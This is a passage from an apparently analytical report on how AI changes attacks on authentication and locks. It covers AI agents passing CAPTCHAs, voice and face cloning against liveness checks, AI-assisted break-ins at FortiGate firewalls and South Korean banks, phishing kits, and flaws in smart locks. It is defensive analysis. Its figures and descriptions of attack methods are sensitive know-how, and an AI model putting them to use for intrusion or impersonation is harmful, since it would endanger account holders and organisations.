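| All ten types, plain page | 90.0% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| All ten types, cluttered page | 79.2% | 65.8% | 70.4% |
| Harder versions of five types | 62.0% | 24.0% | 37.0% |
| Eight types, checking only the answer | 88.0% | 71.3% | 65.8% |
| The same eight, also checking clicks and movements | 23.8% | 45.0% | 26.3% |

The last two rows suggest that these agents found it much harder to behave like a person than to find the right answer. But they were general-purpose agents, and specialised training may reduce that difficulty. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), such training raised an open model's success rate on CAPTCHAs from 39.3% to 84.2%. That model wasn't trained to pass the movement checks in the table, but a similar approach might work for them.

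Attackers can also improve their odds by trying repeatedly. In *COGNITION* (2025), models solved an average of 42.3% of puzzles on the first try. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 81% of the time. An attacker creating thousands of accounts can also tolerate some failures.

None of these results comes from a live CAPTCHA service, and Song and colleagues did not try to reproduce everything such services check. But the models tested are older than GPT-6 Astra and its successors, so today's agents probably do better. Some systems recognise their users by their typing rhythm or how they hold a phone. The CAPTCHA studies don't test whether AI can copy one particular person's habits, because any human-like behaviour is enough to pass.

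### What has become cheaper

Cloning a voice used to require hours of recordings. Among the programs that Hong, Jiang and colleagues compare, the one with the lowest requirements needs 30 seconds to two minutes of speech and about ten minutes of training. Paid services cost about $0.73 to $645 per voice. But the high acceptance rates came from clones trained on 20 minutes of speech, and a clone made from 30 seconds might be accepted less often.

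People may be easier to fool than machines. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which clones made from a few seconds of audio often fooled listeners. Such clones could fool a receptionist who recognises people by voice, but the study doesn't show that they would pass an automated check. According to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), clones can also say things the victim never said. Asking a caller to read out a random sentence is therefore less useful than it was when impostors had only recordings.

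Firc and colleagues say that one public photo, a consumer graphics card and a few minutes of setup can be enough for a live face swap. A graphics card at that price would count as standard equipment under ENISA's smartcard rules. Targeting another victim takes little more than another photo, so the phase ENISA calls exploitation takes little effort. The victim also can't replace their face as they could a stolen password.

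How much AI changes the skill an attacker needs is harder to measure. Researchers ran these tests themselves, without novices, so there is no figure for how much AI helps novices fake voices or faces. Free software that needs little setup has presumably reduced the expertise needed to make a fake, but that is only part of an attack.

Spanish police arrested a man who allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people in video identity checks, according to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026). He wanted digital certificates, which people in Spain use for legally recognised signatures. Besides deepfakes, he allegedly used forged documents, 24 devices and more than 320 phone lines. His face-changing software briefly failed and showed the camera his real face. AI may have made the disguise cheap, but he still needed a lot of equipment,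 and every attempt risked exposing him.

### Logins that a perfect fake can't pass

Some defences work even if nobody can tell a fake face from a real one. Temoshok and colleagues allow biometrics only with a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone or security key. They also recommend that the user's own device compare the faces. The website then never receives a picture, and the face only unlocks a key on the phone, such as a passkey. A remote attacker with a perfect copy of the owner's face would therefore still need the phone.

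Passkeys also resist phishing because each one works only with the site it was created for. Better deepfakes don't weaken this protection against remote attackers, whereas a detector may need retraining each time new deepfake software appears.

If a central server compares the faces, Temoshok and colleagues require the server to authenticate the camera, or the device containing it, first. This makes it harder to inject fake images. The usual cap of 100 failed attempts still applies, with delays after ten consecutive failures. For systems without adequate liveness tests, the cap is 50 and delays begin after five.

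A device-bound key can't help a new customer who hasn't registered a device, or an existing customer who has lost theirs. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes the liveness test as the sole barrier to identity theft when people open accounts remotely or recover high-security ones. A bank that protects everyday logins with passkeys but restores access after a video selfie still relies on its ability to spot fakes. It could ask for a second registered device or a visit to a branch, but that would inconvenience customers who really have lost their phones.

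### Face and voice readers on doors

Most of these findings do not apply well to a biometric reader at a supervised entrance. According to *Face Deepfakes* (2025), a review of the technology, deepfakes have difficulty fooling physical systems such as border control, despite evidence that they can fool online ones. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) suggests this may be because someone attacking an online check works in private and can easily try again. At an office entrance, a guard may notice a person holding a screen up to the reader, and a camera may record each failed attempt.

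A door reader also belongs to the building, so a visitor would have to tamper with it or its network to inject a fake image, whereas an online attacker can control the phone or laptop that supplies the picture. The face-swap and age-check results are therefore weak evidence about doors. The DHS tests are more relevant because they used fakes that people showed to a camera, although a door reader may have sensors that phones lack. AI can produce the image for such a fake, but someone still has to print it, display it or make it into a mask, and bring it to the door.

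Identity checks at doors have some disadvantages of their own. The active system that met every DHS threshold took 23 seconds per person, which would cause a long queue on a busy morning, so building managers may prefer a passive test. But outdoor readers also have to work at night, and passive systems rejected genuine users most often in low light. An attacker at an unwatched side door has some of the privacy of an online attack. A guard may also be less help with a voice reader, since playing a recording is less conspicuous than wearing a mask.

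Some buildings let residents open the door from anywhere with a phone app. If the app checks their face remotely, an attacker could try to fool that check as they would an online login, with no guard or camera watching, and go to the building only once the door was open.

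## What has AI changed in real attacks on accounts?

Criminals now use AI in real break-ins, and so far it has mainly helped them attack more targets rather than better-defended ones. In early 2026, an attacker with limited skills used commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 firewalls protected only by weak passwords. That autumn, someone used an AI agent against South Korean financial firms, 16 of which reported breaches. Investigators have good evidence of what these attackers used AI for, but it is much harder to tell how many of the break-ins would have happened without it.

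### The FortiGate campaign

FortiGate is a line of firewalls, devices that sit between a company's network and the internet. Administrators can log in to them remotely, and employees often connect through them when working from home. Anyone who controls the firewall is well placed to reach the systems behind it.

The fullest account of the campaign is *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, published in February 2026. Between 11 January and 18 February, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries, or about 15 a day. Some organisations had more than one device breached, so there were fewer victims than devices.

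The firewalls' owners had left administrators' login pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second factor. The attacker searched for such pages and tried commonly reused passwords. AWS found no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls' software.

Each firewall's configuration contained more passwords and a description of the network, which the attacker used to get further into the network. At several organisations, they took the complete database of login credentials. They also targeted backup servers, which suggests they were preparing for ransomware, since a victim that can restore its files has less reason to pay.

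The attacker used at least two commercial AI services. One wrote most of the tools and produced step-by-step plans with time estimates and expected success rates. Another helped when the attacker got stuck inside a network. Once, the attacker gave it the full internal layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more systems.

The plans were technically accurate, but when a network didn't match them, the attacker couldn't fix the failed attack or think of another approach. The attacker's notes record repeated failures because victims had installed updates or closed off the targeted services, and describe one victim's main systems as "well-protected". The attacker moved on to someone else when the defences were good.

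In ENISA's terms, this attacker was at most "proficient", even with AI. In RAND's trial, chatbots also helped novices more with starting an attack than with finishing one.

### What AI added to weak passwords

AWS concludes that the campaign would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team. This is most convincing for the software, because the attacker had many custom tools in several programming languages, which would normally suggest a group of developers. AI-written scripts also read hundreds of firewall configurations, which would take a long time by hand.

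AI was probably much less important for getting in. Programs that search the internet for login pages and try common passwords are far older than chatbots, and someone running one ten years ago could have got into a lot of badly protected firewalls. The attacker didn't need the password-guessing models trained on leaks either, because any list of guesses starts with common passwords.

So AI probably made the most difference after the first login, which is also when the attacker failed most often. AWS doesn't say how many of the 600 devices led to a deeper break-in. If few did, the 600 figure mostly measures how many firewalls had bad passwords.

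A second factor would have stopped most of this at the start, because a correct password alone wouldn't have opened the firewall. AWS recommends a second factor for all administrator and remote logins. That advice also predates chatbots, but the owners of at least 600 devices hadn't followed it.

### The South Korean banks

The South Korean breaches came to light on 30 September 2026. By 14 October, 16 financial firms had reported incidents that exposed about 100,000 personal records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026). The records included names, contact details and national registration numbers. Regulators had found no evidence that the attackers obtained account or card numbers.

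The breaches varied widely in size. Shinhan Bank reported one affecting about 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000. *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) gives much lower figures for KB Kookmin Bank (119 customers) and Hana Bank (89). Two firms account for most of the people affected, so the count of 16 breached firms makes the attacks seem more uniformly successful than they were.

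The attackers avoided the banks' core networks and looked for easier ways in through systems for employees, contractors and loan agents (Park, 2026, *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*). One likely technique was credential stuffing, trying usernames and passwords stolen from one service on another. It works because people reuse passwords, and even a long password offers no protection once it has leaked. An intruder needs only one neglected system, so heavy spending doesn't guarantee protection. Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana had together spent about $92 million on information security the year before.

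The evidence that AI took part is fairly strong. The security company CrowdStrike traced the attacks it investigated to one internet address. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, says the server there was running an open-source AI agent made for penetration testing, which is authorised hacking to check a network's security. The attacker used the agent mainly to find weaknesses and break into particular services. AI did more of the work here than in the FortiGate case, where it planned attacks and wrote tools but the attacker still had to carry out much of the work.

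CrowdStrike also found saved Claude Code sessions, including one in which the attacker asked for help finding places to sell Korean data. The agent that did the hacking ran mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and some of the Claude Code sessions used models from companies other than Anthropic. So it is unclear how much Anthropic's own model contributed, even though several headlines and reports mention Claude.

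The attacker's identity is less certain. CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. It also published details of a possible suspect but could not confirm the link, according to Stanciuc's *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (2026). A man who answered a phone number in the report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). In mid-October, regulators were still investigating whether one group was behind all the breaches, so CrowdStrike's evidence may not apply to every firm on the list.

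South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said people could now easily use AI to hack "even without specialized skills" (Smalley 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). That may be true, and RAND's test of an agent on practice systems supports it, but these attacks are not good evidence for it because nobody has established how skilled the attacker was. In one session, the user asked for a security researcher's CV, which could mean they had some training or only wanted to look as if they did.

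CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers made the narrower claim that AI "allows one human to target many customers" in a short time. The evidence fits this claim better, since the campaign lasted only from late September to early October. But a skilled person with ordinary automated tools can also attack several companies in two weeks, particularly if the companies share the same weaknesses.

### How phishing gets past a strong password

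In both campaigns, the attackers benefited from passwords that were weak, reused or already stolen. Phishing also works on strong, unique passwords that haven't been stolen. The attacker sends a message that leads the victim to a fake login page, where the victim types in the password. Neither a longer password nor a limit on login attempts helps, because the attacker then has the correct password and needs only one attempt.

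A six-digit code from a phone app stops an attacker who has only the password. But the attacker can also ask for the code on a fake page and use it on the real site before it expires. Datadog's *Hook, Line, And Vault* (2026) follows one set of phishing pages that collected only basic login details in September 2025 but also requested codes by February 2026. Datadog doesn't attribute the change to AI. Criminals were learning to get round codes long before they had chatbots, so not every phishing attack that does this is due to AI.

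AI could still help by writing more persuasive messages. The best controlled comparison is probably *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), in which Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. In the fully automated group, AI searched for public information about each person and wrote an email to suit them. The shares who clicked the link were:

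| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with a person checking and improving it | 56% |

AI did as well as the experts, but not measurably better. Each group had only about 25 people, so the study could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points in either direction. The figures also overstate how many accounts an attacker would have opened, because they count clicks on a link, and not everyone who clicks hands over a password.

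The gap between the generic email and the other three is much larger. Personal messages work, but most phishing emails were generic because someone had to research and write each personal one. If software can do that work, an attacker can send everyone the kind of email that used to be reserved for valuable targets. The models in the study date from 2024, and current ones are unlikely to be worse at this.

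### AI in a phishing service

Many criminals rent their phishing tools. Varonis' *Meet Bluekit* (April 2026) describes one such service, BlueKit, which offers more than 40 imitation websites, automatic purchase of web addresses, ways to get round second factors, and an AI assistant. Customers used to buy these parts from different sellers and connect them themselves. According to SecurityWeek, Varonis got into BlueKit's control panel and found that customers could manage their web addresses, fake pages and stolen logins in one place.

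The company calls BlueKit "AI-powered", but the AI did little of this when Varonis looked. According to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, the assistant was at an early stage and produced only outlines of phishing campaigns. By June, BlueKit was in active use, with about 70 new web addresses in a week, according to ThreatCluster's *Bluekit Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Operational at Scale* (2026). The AI assistant drafted emails, while the service captured logins with a method that doesn't depend on AI, showing victims the genuine login page through a browser that the attacker controlled.

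BlueKit makes phishing easier for people without technical skills, but mostly, it seems, because it puts everything in one package. A beginner with the same package and a few emails copied from elsewhere might do nearly as well.

The same problem affects a figure from the security company Huntress, which saw 1,380% more device-code phishing in the first four months of 2026 than in the second half of 2025, according to Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026). Device-code phishing tricks victims into approving the attacker's device on a genuine login page. Huntress links much of the activity to subscription services that combine AI-powered workflows with ready-made infrastructure and phishing kits, so the figure doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of making the technique easy to rent. The nearly fifteenfold increase may also have started from a very low level.

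### Which second factors resist phishing?

Passkeys resist phishing best, because each one is tied to a single site and won't work on a fake page. Physical security keys that use the same technology give the same protection. NIST doesn't count typed codes as phishing-resistant, whether they come by text message or from an app.

| Login | Attacker has stolen the password | Victim uses a fake or relayed login page | Victim approves the attacker's device on the real site |
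|---|---|---|---|
| Password only | Gets in | Gets in | Gets in |
| Password and six-digit code | Stopped | Gets in if the victim enters the code | Gets in |
| Password and approval on a phone | Stopped unless the owner approves | Gets in if the owner approves | Gets in |
| Passkey or security key | Stopped | Stopped | Gets in |

The last column shows why device-code phishing matters. The victim logs in to the genuine site, so the passkey works normally, but the victim then approves the attacker's sign-in by mistake. An organisation can prevent this by turning off device-code sign-in for people who don't need it. A site also loses much of the benefit of passkeys if it lets users fall back on a password and a code, because the attacker can ask for those instead.

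This protection works even if nobody can tell whether AI wrote the message. Advice to look for spelling mistakes and awkward phrasing is now much less useful. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest*, reports that the security company ReliaQuest lists the loss of these signs among AI's main effects. ReliaQuest recommends confirming sensitive requests, such as payments, through a separate channel.

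Even a weaker second factor would have made the FortiGate campaign much less effective, because the attacker was trying passwords in bulk and had no user to trick into completing the login. An organisation without a second factor shouldn't wait for passkeys before adding one.

### Were attackers short of labour?

AI seems to have saved attackers a lot of work in these cases. How much that matters depends on whether the work had been holding them back. Adrian Sanabria, a security researcher and writer, thinks it had. In *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (2026), he argues that there have always been more easy targets than criminals could attack, which protected most organisations with poor security.

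His main example is the theft of data from Uber in 2016. Two criminals paid a programmer to write a script that checked which leaked passwords still gave access to companies' private code, and it found more than 100,000. They ranked the companies by the popularity of their websites, attacked Uber, and used only one of the other working passwords before their arrest.

Sanabria thinks AI agents can now work through such lists. He cites research by the consulting firm NorForge, which found criminals using an open-source agent that pursues whatever goal it is given. Some gave it an instruction of two or three words, such as to find credit card details, and it succeeded. The agent failed about 90% of the time, but each attempt cost $4.17 and each successful break-in cost about $50.

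At that price, a high failure rate hardly matters. Suppose a break-in at a small, poorly secured shop is worth $300 to a criminal (an invented figure). A skilled attacker who could earn more elsewhere in the same day would ignore the shop, but a criminal using an agent would make a profit of $250.

The opposing view is that attackers already had cheap stolen passwords and automated tools, so AI has changed less than the headlines suggest. The Uber case supports this view too, since in 2016 one hired programmer could produce 100,000 working passwords without AI. But if passwords were already that easy to get, attackers must have been short of something else. Labour is an obvious candidate, so the two views are more compatible on this point than they look.

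A better objection is that the labour of breaking in may not have been the main constraint, and the $50 figure leaves out the others. The Uber attackers stopped because the police caught them. They had also started with the most popular companies, and many further down the list may have had nothing worth stealing. After a break-in, a criminal still has to find a buyer or collect a ransom without being identified. AI can help with some of this, and the South Korean attacker asked for such help, but each extra victim gives investigators another chance to find the culprit.

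Evidence on what most criminals do with AI is mixed. ReliaQuest found that AI let them achieve more with less effort but didn't fundamentally change how they break in. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (June 2026) found that criminals were using AI to speed up routine tasks, but that the expected move to fully autonomous hacking had not happened. Both findings fit Sanabria's argument about labour, because faster routine work would let criminals reach more targets. Rapid7's finding about autonomous hacking may already be out of date, because the South Korean attacks came three months later.

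The South Korean inspections are probably the best 2026 evidence that there are still many easy targets. Regulators checked 555 financial firms and found security deficiencies at 130, including missing updates and gaps in login checks. Only 16 firms had reported breaches by 14 October, so at least 114 firms with known weaknesses had not reported one. Some may have had breaches they hadn't noticed. These were regulated financial companies that had received repeated warnings, so small businesses elsewhere are unlikely to be better protected.

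Sanabria is therefore probably right that AI makes it worthwhile to attack organisations that criminals used to leave alone. Being small or having a long record without incidents is no longer much reassurance. How large the effect has been so far is a separate question.

### What incident reports can't show

An incident report has no comparison group. We can't measure AI's uplift in the FortiGate campaign because nobody can observe how many firewalls the same attacker would have got into without AI. AWS's judgement that the campaign would have needed a larger team comes from people with a lot of experience of such attacks, but it is still an estimate. Controlled trials such as RAND's can measure uplift, but only on practice systems.

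The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. The FortiGate attacker left plans and stolen data on a server that anyone could open. CrowdStrike found the South Korean attacker's AI sessions in open directories, and NorForge could watch criminals use their agent because the criminals hadn't secured it. In all three cases, investigators learned about the AI because the attacker was careless. A careful attacker who used AI just as much would leave fewer traces, and a report on the attack might not mention AI.

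Public cases may make AI look mainly like a tool for unskilled people, because they are more likely to leave their files exposed. These cases may also understate how much AI helps in difficult attacks, which skilled people are better able to carry out and hide. So although the FortiGate attacker, using the models of early 2026, gave up on well-defended networks, that doesn't show the most anyone can do with AI.

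Companies also have incentives to exaggerate AI's role. Security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, and a bank that has lost its customers' data may prefer to blame AI rather than a missing update. The South Korean regulators didn't accept that excuse. Shin Jin-chang, the Financial Services Commission official who chaired the emergency meeting, called it "deeply troubling" that firms were still failing to meet basic security requirements.

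The South Korean regulators could produce better statistics. They know which of 555 firms had which weaknesses on a particular date. If they repeated the inspection every year and recorded which firms were later breached, they could see whether attackers were breaching a growing share of the weak firms. This would test Sanabria's prediction more directly than another account of a single campaign, although a rise wouldn't prove that AI was responsible.

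## Does AI help people open physical locks, or only explain them?

Nobody appears to have published a trial of whether AI helps people pick locks, so the evidence on physical locks is indirect. Most of it suggests that AI can explain a mechanical lock well but does little to help anyone open one. The closest trial with beginners took place in a biology laboratory, where 5.2% of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Burglars rarely seem to pick locks anyway. Electronic locks are more exposed because AI can search their software and rules for mistakes without anyone touching the lock.

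### What a mechanical lock checks

An ordinary pin lock opens when every pin is at the right height at the same time. A lock with five pins and six possible heights for each has 7,776 possible keys, too many to carry around and try. But picking works because anything that puts the pins at the right heights can open the lock, even if it isn't a key.

A person picking a lock can't see the pins inside the cylinder, so they have to judge the pins' positions from tiny movements and changes in resistance. These sensations differ between locks, and beginners easily misread them. Learning to use a car's clutch is similar. An instructor can explain it in a minute, but the learner keeps stalling until they can feel where the clutch starts to grip.

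Skill at picking locks is tacit knowledge. A chatbot can explain pins and their heights as often as the learner likes, but it can't feel the lock, and a beginner who doesn't yet recognise a sensation can't describe it well enough to ask about it. Burglars seem to have needed practice too. According to a 2008 press report reposted on the mailing list Information Security News, gangs in Japan kept lock cylinders at their hideouts to practise on.

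### Knowing and doing in the laboratory

Like opening locks, laboratory biology depends on practised hands and eyes, so Hong and colleagues' trial is the best human evidence available. The beginners worked in 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant items. The AI group used leading models from mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result.

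Far fewer people in both the internet and AI groups completed the core sequence than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI, and a survey of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%.

AI did help people get further. The researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group succeeded. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. RAND's chatbot trial had a similar pattern.

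Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn skills like sterile technique better from a demonstration than from text. Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people with AI came to find it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

AI helped much more with work on a computer. In a separate study, Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology questions and programming problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a rise of about 3.4-fold (the study's figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio). Experts had also answered four of the question sets without AI, and novices with AI beat them on three.

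The two studies suggest a gap between knowing what to do and being able to do it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) uses the term "real uplift" for AI help that enables a beginner to perform a complex technical task competently. Its pilot was too small to produce statistically significant results.

Tacit knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The two studies had different participants and tasks, and the laboratory results don't closely match how much each task depended on practised skill. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it takes sterile technique and an eye for healthy cells. It was much easier than they expected, and AI helped most there, with the AI group succeeding about six days sooner. Participants struggled more with assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and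 materials, a problem that a better model might fix.

### Why locks may be different

AI may have a smaller effect on lock picking than on biology. A lock responds at once, while a cell culture can take days to fail, so someone with a practice lock can learn from hundreds of attempts without asking for advice. Lock picking also involves fewer decisions that AI can help with, such as choosing materials. In the laboratory trial, 60% of the AI group uploaded pictures for the models to examine, but a photo of a lock doesn't show the pins.

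Hobbyists have also published a lot of free instruction, much of it on video, which could limit how much AI adds. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI improved scores on seven of eight sets of problems. For the other set, the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and novices with AI scored 0.53, against 0.58 for those without it. Missing instructions and some refusals by the models also affected those scores, but the result hints that AI may add little when people already have the best source.

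AI may still help beginners open some cheap locks, because these are so easy to pick that a little help could be enough. In the laboratory, AI helped most clearly with cell culture, which more than half of the internet group managed without it. A trial with practice locks would cost much less than eight weeks in a laboratory, and until someone runs one, any estimate of the effect's size is a guess.

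### Hours of study and hours of practice

An invented example shows why the balance between study and practice matters. Suppose that opening a certain kind of lock takes four hours of study, 40 hours of practice and 12 minutes at the door, and that a chatbot cuts the study time by 75%. Suppose that a digital attack takes four hours of study, 30 hours of writing tools and one hour to run, and that an AI agent cuts the time for study and tool-writing by 90%.

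| Hours | Lock, no AI | Lock, chatbot | Digital, no AI | Digital, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Practice or tool-writing | 40 | 40 | 30 | 3 |
| At the door or running | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **44.2** | **41.2** | **35** | **4.4** |
| **Time saved** | | **7%** | | **87%** |

Much of this difference comes from comparing a chatbot with an agent. If the digital attacker had only the chatbot, and it cut only study time, the attacker would save three hours out of 35, or about 9%. The agent saves so much because it can write the tools itself. A person learning to open the lock still has to practice, so even an explanation that eliminated study would save only 9% of the time needed.

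If AI coaching also cut practice by a quarter, the time saved on the lock would rise from 7% to 29%, which would change the answer. Such a cut is plausible because the AI group in the laboratory needed fewer attempts to grow cells successfully, but there is no comparable evidence for locks.

The burglar doesn't have to repeat the study and practice for a second lock of the same kind, but still has to spend 12 minutes at the door, where a neighbour might notice. AI doesn't shorten that time in this example.

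### Could a robot do the handling?

A robot that could already pick locks would make a person's 40 hours of practice unnecessary. No study here tests a robot on picking a lock, but two from 2026 test parts of the problem, one on working out how a mechanism fits together and the other on moving objects.

Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, had a language model direct a robot arm on a "Lockbox", a mechanical puzzle that researchers also use to study problem-solving in animals. Its wooden panel had four moving parts, each with two positions. Some parts blocked others in a pattern that the model had to work out. The robot solved the puzzle by moving one particular part.

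The model, OpenAI's o1, only chose which part to move next, and an existing control system moved the arm. The researchers ran ten trials with each of three kinds of information: an ordinary camera picture, a picture with depth measurements, and an exact written list of every part's position. Each trial allowed 20 moves.

The model solved the puzzle in 80% of trials, whether it had ordinary pictures or the exact list. A simple program based on how people solve such puzzles had a 100% success rate. Surprisingly, the model needed fewer moves with the pictures, reaching 80% success within 11 moves, compared with 15 with the list. The program, using the same list, reached 80% within nine moves.

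Zenkri and Brock suspected that the model's mistakes about what it saw were helping it. The model misread the result of about 22% of its moves with ordinary pictures, but only 5% with the exact list. They tested the idea in a simulated version of the puzzle, using another OpenAI model, GPT-4o. The simulation gave the model exact positions but sometimes reported the opposite of what a move had done. The model solved 23% of trials when no reports were false and about two-thirds when 40% were.

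This result is strange, because reports that were false half the time would carry no information, and 40% is close to that. The likely explanation is that the model used accurate reports badly. When a part wouldn't move, an accurate report showed the model the same situation again, and it often repeated a sequence of moves it had already tried. A false report could break this loop. Such loops appeared in about 80% of trials with accurate reports and became less common as the share of false reports rose to 40%.

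That account doesn't explain why the depth pictures also slowed the model down, even though it misread them more often than ordinary ones, and the researchers don't know the reason. With ten trials of each kind, the difference between 11 and 15 moves could also be luck. Both models are old, and newer ones may not get stuck in the same way.

The Lockbox is also a poor substitute for a door lock, because its parts are in plain view and the robot's own control system handled touch and force. The study tests whether a model can reason about a mechanism, which is the part of lock picking that an explanation already covers.

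*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by Anthropic that come closer to the physical handling involved in opening a lock. Language models controlled a simulated robot arm and attempted kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. When the models had to direct every movement, the best one completed 5.5% of the tasks and several completed none, even though the simulation paused while they computed their next action and they received readings from force sensors in the gripper.

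The arm was a simulated version of the one in the Lockbox study. The two studies used different tasks and models, but a model that only had to choose the next move succeeded far more often than models that also had to carry it out.

Models did much better when a separate, pretrained controller proposed movements and the models only approved or corrected them. But on familiar tasks, every model did worse than the controller alone, partly because the models overruled it when it was right. On three new tasks that the controller couldn't complete alone, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of attempts. A simple pointer that identified the object the model was looking at and gave its distance raised that model's success on a set of ten tasks from 6% to 32%. Depth images made little difference, which fits the Lockbox result.

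So a language model may not need to control movement well itself if someone connects it to a robot controller that does. Berman and colleagues warn that testing a model alone will understate what it can do with such a controller. To pick locks this way, someone would first have to build a controller that could interpret the faint responses of hidden pins, which takes much more precision than carrying a plate. The robot would also have to stand at the door, where it would look more suspicious than a person with a key.

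But progress is fast. Anthropic's combined score for its robotics tests rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. The tests predate GPT-6.2 Astra and other models from late 2026. AI's current weakness in handling objects is therefore a poor basis for a standard that has to last ten years.

### Electronic locks and the rules behind them

An attacker may be able to open an electronic lock without touching it. A lock controlled by a phone app depends on rules about who counts as its owner, who can invite guests and what happens when the owner removes a guest. A mistake in those rules may let an attacker in even if the bolt is strong and the encryption is sound.

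Fang, Liu and Xing (2026), in *Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning*, used AI to look for such mistakes. They used a language model to turn a written description of how a device manages access into a precise logical model. A conventional program then searched this logical model for any sequence of events that let someone take over the device or control it without permission. The program can check every possibility within the logical model, which a person reading the description could hardly do.

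They applied this to 27 connected home devices, including smart locks, and found 35 flaws, 30 of them new. They confirmed all the new flaws on real devices and reported them to the manufacturers. Fourteen manufacturers acknowledged the flaws and began releasing fixes.

Previously, a specialist usually had to build a logical model of each new system by hand. In a test on 29 sets of access rules, about two-thirds of the flaws could be checked without human help, and the logical models for the rest needed an average of 2.3 corrections to work. The researchers also tried five language models, none newer than 2025, on three devices. Four of the five produced at least one logical model that revealed a real flaw without human help. The search for flaws took less than half a second.

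The study shows AI taking over a large part of the expert work, which the robotics tests don't. It still doesn't measure uplift, because specialists designed the system and there was no comparison group of beginners or of specialists working without it. Someone also has to supply an accurate description of the rules, which may be difficult if the manufacturer keeps them private. Some of the flaws help only a person who has already been a guest or had access to the device.

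Agents can also find flaws in the apps that control devices. *MobileCybench* (2026) reports that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found a previously unreported flaw in a smart-home app, rated 7.1 out of 10 for severity, and showed that an attacker could exploit it. The test assumed that the victim's phone already had a malicious app on it, so an attacker would first have to get one onto the phone.

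Physical tasks also limit AI when it examines the software inside a device. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) had agents search for flaws in the built-in software of small electronic devices. To check its ideas about Bluetooth, an agent asked the researchers to buy test equipment, recommended brands and models, and then needed them to operate the devices by hand.

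The agent had reported an encryption flaw, but it withdrew the claim after Bluetooth traffic captured with the equipment showed that the device never used the code in question. Bajaj and colleagues found that without such checks, agents produced many guesses that were hard to confirm. An attacker with an AI agent may therefore still need a copy of the lock, some equipment and time to test it. These requirements are much less of an obstacle than 40 hours of practice, and the attacker can do all the testing at home.

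People have found serious weaknesses in electronic locks without any obvious help from AI. In *Hacking Electronic Safes*, Schneier quotes a researcher who said he needed "no specialized hardware" to open almost any safe with a certain type of lock.

A flaw in shared software can also affect far more locks than a weakness in one cylinder. Fortune (2026) describes a man whom a manufacturer's servers treated as the owner of nearly 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners in 24 countries. He reported the problem instead of exploiting it. The case is evidence about scale more than about AI, but the same kind of mistake in a lock company's servers could affect thousands of doors at once, while a burglar who picks locks has to visit each house.

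Manufacturers can use the same methods to find flaws before they sell a device. Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) reports that a machine-learning system found flaws in smart homes 38% faster than random testing, with 64% fewer actions. Random testing is a weak baseline, so this doesn't show an advantage over a skilled tester. A manufacturer can often fix a software flaw with an update, whereas the owner of a weak mechanical lock has to replace it. But the update has to reach the lock, and people may keep a front-door lock longer than its manufacturer supports it.

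### How burglars get in

Most burglars have no need for AI advice on locks, because there is an easier way in. National police figures for homes in Japan in 2023, which ARC Watching's *防犯対策の強化が求められる戸建住宅* (2025) reproduces, show that burglars used an unlocked door or window in 46.3% of cases and broke glass in 35.8%. Local figures from Hiroshima Prefecture, which cover all break-in thefts in 2024, and from Tochigi Prefecture, which cover homes, are similar:

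| Area | Unlocked | Broken glass | Everything else, including unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2023 | 46.3% | 35.8% | 17.9% |
| Hiroshima, 2024 | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Tochigi | 34% | 49% | 17% |

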